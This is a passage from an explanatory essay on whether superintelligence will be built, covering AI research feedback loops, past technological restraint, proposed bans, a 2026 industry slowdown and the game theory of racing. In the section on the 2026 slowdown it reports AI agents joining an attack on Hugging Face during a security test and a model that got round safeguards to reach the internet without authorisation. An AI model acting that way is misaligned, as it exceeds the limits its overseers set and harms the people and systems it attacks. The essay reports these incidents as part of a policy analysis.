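Their estimate of σ was 2.58 when they counted raw compute and −0.10 when they counted experiments close to the size of the largest models. A negative value is impossible in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean fixed proportions. The estimates differ because the largest models grew faster than compute became cheaper, so a full-size experiment became more expensive.

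Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. If the ratio of research to training compute was constant, its size wouldn't affect the result, but if it changed over the decade, both results could be wrong.

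The bottleneck might also ease as AI improves. If a test on a network a thousandth of the full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a developer can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. Better researchers might learn to predict more from smaller tests. Whitfill and Wu's model omits this possibility.

A second bottleneck is the compute for training the improved systems. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that many past improvements in algorithms pay off mainly in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which ability C depends on the quality of the algorithms, A, and training compute, T:

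C = min(A, T) × T

With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect until the developer buys more compute. But developers may have found this sort of algorithm because they expected more compute every year. An AI system with a fixed stock of chips would have a reason to look for other kinds of algorithm.

The stock of chips can also grow, because AI that earns more money can pay for more of them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, describe further feedback loops in which AI improves chip design and then chip production. These loops could overcome a shortage of compute, though factories take years to build.

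### What developers have measured

Most of the 2026 evidence about AI doing AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a shift from staff writing all the code to agents writing and editing entire files. Cunningham and colleagues report some of its figures. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. The company also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

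Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because a longer program isn't necessarily a better one. The comparison of decisions is more interesting, since sceptics often say that machines lack judgement about what to try next. In other tests, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging.

Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR put the figure at between 1.4 and 2 times. People aren't good at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a controlled trial in early 2025, METR found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, although they thought it had made them faster.

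OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) describes a chart of the median OpenAI researcher's daily AI use, which rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that a steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The $120-an-hour engineer in Ord's comparison would cost $960 for an eight-hour day. OpenAI presumably thinks this AI use is worthwhile, but the chart doesn't show how much faster its research is going.

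Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to check whether the loop can already sustain itself. They measure ability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which rises by about 4.5 points each time algorithms become twice as efficient. If r is 1, progress keeps pace only if each 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, or adds about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. If AI now makes them four times as productive, each point has added about 9 per cent, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is roughly 4.

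At 9 per cent, each doubling of efficiency would take about a third longer than the last if the number of people and chips stayed fixed. The loop would help, but its effect would fade without other inputs. If research productivity had only doubled, the figure would be about 4 per cent rather than 9.

The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain numbers. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold falls from 15 per cent to about 7 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and think the gain per point is rising. In the METR note, two of them say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That is reasonable, but there is no good evidence so far that one has begun.

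Forecasts also differ, partly because they concern different events. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. AI could build its own successors without tripling that growth rate if it built them no faster than people do.

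### Where the loop would stop

Even a loop with r well above 1 has to end. Some of its parts have little room to improve. If the software that runs calculations on a chip is 50 per cent efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. If training has two necessary stages that each use half the compute, cutting one stage's compute to zero only doubles the overall efficiency. AI may improve the easy parts very quickly and then stall until it can improve the difficult ones, and even after that the physical limits of hardware remain.

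The loop may also improve some abilities much more than others. AI research has many tasks that a computer can score, such as making a program run faster, and a system could become superhuman at those but still negotiate badly. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Narrow acceleration wouldn't directly produce a superintelligence, but such a system might discover a way to learn new skills from very little data, which would help with almost everything.

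How far the loop gets depends on how quickly r falls as the easier improvements run out. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and drops by 0.05 with each doubling of software efficiency. It reaches 1 after four doublings, and progress then begins to slow. By then, software would be 16 times as efficient. That gain is worth about 18 points on the Capabilities Index, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If r dropped by only 0.005 with each doubling, progress would keep accelerating for 40 doublings, a trillionfold gain. Forethought guesses that software may have about that much room to improve.

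Nobody has measured how quickly r falls or knows how many points on the index separate today's systems from a superintelligence. Reaching that level might take more than four doublings, and forty might go far past it. Nothing in the model makes the loop stop near the human level, although it could stop there if progress depended on human data or judgement.

A loop that never accelerates could still lead to superintelligence. At r = 0.7, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would take 27 years with a fixed stock of chips, and developers are buying more chips every year. A low r is therefore mainly a reason to expect superintelligence later. To conclude that it will never arrive, a sceptic would also have to show that the other inputs will stop growing too soon, or that the best possible software on the best affordable hardware would still not be superintelligent.

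## Whether people will choose not to build it

AI systems that improve themselves would still need people to supply chips and electricity, at least at first, and people could refuse. Chalmers called this kind of refusal a motivational defeater and thought it was the most likely thing to prevent superintelligence. A fair way to judge how likely it is would be to look at whether people have turned down technologies they wanted. Dennett's bridge across the Atlantic is little help here because hardly anyone wants it.

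### Technologies that people turned down

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people regularly choose not to develop technologies that they could. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. A technology can also go undeveloped without anyone objecting to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affects bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

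AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. To judge whether such restraint could work for superintelligence, it helps to know what stopped each technology, how strong the incentive to pursue it was, how visible a violation would be and whether the restraint lasted.

Human cloning is probably the best example of restraint by common consent. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys in the same way. Nobody is known to have cloned a person. Dozens of countries ban it, but the United States has no federal ban and nobody seems to have done it there either. Most people find the idea repugnant, and it is dangerous, since it took 277 attempts to produce Dolly. The financial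 incentive is also weak.

A secretly cloned child would be hard to detect, because investigators would have to know which child to test. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a similar taboo by editing the genes of embryos that became twin girls. The public learned of it after the girls were born, and a court later jailed him for three years. The taboo against cloning humans has lasted nearly thirty years, but his case suggests that one small team could break it.

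Nuclear pulse rockets would be much harder to hide. From 1958 to 1965, American engineers on Project Orion designed a spaceship that would throw small nuclear bombs out behind it and ride on the blasts. In theory it could carry thousands of tonnes. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, and the project lost its funding two years later. France and China didn't sign the treaty and went on testing bombs in the atmosphere for years, yet neither built such a ship, which suggests that a lack of demand mattered at least as much as the law. NASA could reach the Moon with chemical rockets and had no mission that needed anything so large. No country has built a nuclear pulse rocket in the sixty years since, but few governments have had much reason to.

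Supersonic airliners are different because people built them and then gave them up. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet. In 1973, the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. The ban was easy to enforce, since whole towns can hear a sonic boom. Cost probably did more than the ban to stop the aircraft, which could still legally fly supersonic over the oceans. Concorde retired in 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it. But an American company, Boom, flew a small supersonic test jet in January 2025, and President Trump ordered regulators that June to lift the ban.

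In these three cases, the incentive was weak or the product lost money. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what people gave up in three others:

| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the experiments it needs |
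| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Accidents, and local protests that became national movements |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for covid-19 | Ethics boards have more to fear from harming volunteers than from delay |

Large gains don't always overcome people's objections. But the gains from geoengineering or a faster vaccine would be spread across the world, while the people who approved them would take most of the blame if something went wrong. An AI company can keep much more of what it gains. Nuclear power is also an imperfect guide to superintelligence because a country can give it up alone. Germany gave up nuclear power while France kept it, and each country largely got what it wanted. A country that doesn't want to live in a world with superintelligence needs every other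 country capable of building it to give it up too.

Violations would be only partly visible. A data centre that uses ten gigawatts is hard to hide from satellites, but an outside observer can't easily tell whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Research into better methods would be easier to hide. Inspectors would therefore need access to the buildings and the computers inside them.

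### Calls for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support for going ahead. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks.

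The statement proposes a ban that would end if both conditions were met. It doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agreed, and they might never agree, so the ban could last ten years or forever.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and pause other advanced AI development until the United States has comprehensive federal rules. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Democratic victories in the November midterm elections have made some kind of AI safety law more likely. But a permanent ban is much harder to pass than a testing requirement. It would need either President Trump's signature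 or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and it wouldn't bind China.

### The slowdown of 2026

AI companies began to slow down in 2026 after a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke through their developers' safeguards. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks.

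In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call on developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. OpenAI halted work again that month. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

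OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI had set. But OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer for a new model.

Governments acted too, though less forcefully. In late September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. The United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on superintelligence. These agreements may make development safer, but neither prevents anyone from building a superintelligence.

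*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, set out what Amodei wanted from Congress and what Anthropic would do in the meantime. The company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

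Amodei wants a law to extend this waiting period to between 60 and 90 days. In the standard model of self-improvement, ten doublings of software efficiency took 1.3 years in the fastest case. If every doubling required a new model, and each model could be used to help build the next only after 60 days, the ten doublings would take about 2.8 years. A waiting period would therefore slow an intelligence explosion considerably but wouldn't prevent one.

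Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants regulators to be able to block models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he doesn't say what those levels should be, and that he describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, calls for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits would change over time, and developers would need stronger safeguards before passing each one. This policy would cap capability, but above the human level. Depending on where regulators set the limit, a system could greatly exceed the best people at nearly everything and still be within it.

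Critics doubt that any of this will be enough. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, quoted by Common Dreams, says nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so deciding case by case could give risky development official approval. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic itself is still racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks a leading company has more power to spread good practices.

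Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delays are good evidence that companies will give up some of their lead when their own systems alarm them, but weak evidence that they would give up superintelligence, which none of them has offered to do. Not every company is slowing down. 凤凰网's *AI巨头同日表态* (2026), a Chinese news article, relays a Financial Times report from 29 November in which the new head of Google DeepMind partly credited recursive self-improvement for faster releases of its Gemini models.

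### The case against stopping

Amodei wants to slow AI development but considers stopping it "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI cures diseases as quickly as he expects, even a short delay could lead to many preventable deaths.

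Others think politics makes restraint hopeless. Grace quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected regulation to fail because "everyone (politicians, voters, lobbyists, business, etc.) likes scientific research and technological development". He also feared the attempt would turn AI researchers against people who work on safety. Grace replies that governments often restrict technologies that create jobs or cure diseases, and her vaccine example supports this. Byrnes may still be right about a permanent ban, because voters who accept years of safety trials expect to get a medicine eventually.

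The argument about rivals is harder to answer. Grace examines it with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and anyone who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. In this arms race, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. She then adds a chance, p, that building by either player causes a catastrophe in which both lose 10 units. If p is 50 per cent, the first player can expect:

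| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| First player holds back | 0 | −10 |
| First player builds | −1 | −6 |

Each player now does best by copying the other. More generally, building alone is worth

(1 − p) × 9 − p × 11 = 9 − 20p

which is worth more than holding back only if p is below 45 per cent. If the rival builds, joining in is worth −1 − 10p, which is better than losing 10 units as long as p is below 90 per cent.

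The payoffs are invented, as Grace says, and they treat a catastrophe as no worse than losing to a rival. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 100 units, building alone would be worthwhile only if p were below about 8 per cent. The 90 per cent threshold wouldn't change, because holding back doesn't protect against a catastrophe the rival causes. Grace cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent, which is close to the lower threshold.

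Across a wide range of risk levels, a sensible player would stop if its rival stopped and build if its rival built. Such players need a reliable way to check on each other, which is why inspections and agreements with China matter. OpenAI similarly asks for common standards among companies, so that careful developers don't lose out to faster ones. Agreement is harder if the players disagree about the risk. Someone who thinks it is one per cent will want to build regardless of what others do, and Amodei says the right choices can make the risks "very small".

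Racing can be a mistake even when a rival won't stop. In a more detailed model, Grace gives unsafe AI a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and assumes that half of one side's safety work also helps the other. The cautious side does best by putting all its effort into safety, although this reduces its chance of winning from 50 per cent to zero, because making its rival's AI safer is worth more to it than winning with unsafe AI. She stresses that the result depends on the numbers she assumes.

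### Delay and permanent absence

A ban that delays superintelligence by twenty years could be very valuable, particularly if researchers use the time to make it safer. But people who expect superintelligence never to exist need a ban that never fails. If p is now the chance that someone succeeds in any given year, and it stays the same, the chance that nobody succeeds in n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Even a 1 per cent chance each year of superintelligence arriving would give about a 63 per cent chance of it arriving within a century, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.63.

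| Chance of success each year | Chance of none in 100 years | Chance of none in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

The number of possible builders matters too. If twenty governments and companies could build a superintelligence, and each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in any year, the chance of none being built in a century would be about 14 per cent.

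Falling costs would increase the number of possible builders. Suppose a superintelligence would cost $100 billion to build today, and hardware kept improving 1.5-fold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate. The price would fall to about $1.7 billion after ten years and $30 million after twenty, even if nobody found a better method. A ban would then have to cover chips as well as AI companies. If Dettmers is right that chips have nearly stopped improving, the project would stay expensive, and governments would have far fewer possible builders to watch.

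The history of other technologies can't show that restraint will be permanent. Nearly thirty years without a human clone is compatible with a taboo that will eventually fail. If there were a 2 per cent chance each year that someone would clone a person, thirty years without a clone would be slightly more likely than not, but the chance of a century without one would be only about 13 per cent.

Permanent restraint is possible, because the yearly risk that someone builds superintelligence could fall. If it began at 1 per cent and shrank by a twentieth every year, the chance that nobody ever succeeded would be about 82 per cent. The risk might fall because a taboo strengthened as generations grew up with it, or because less powerful AI satisfied most of the demand. But it would have to keep falling even as the machines needed to break the ban became cheaper.
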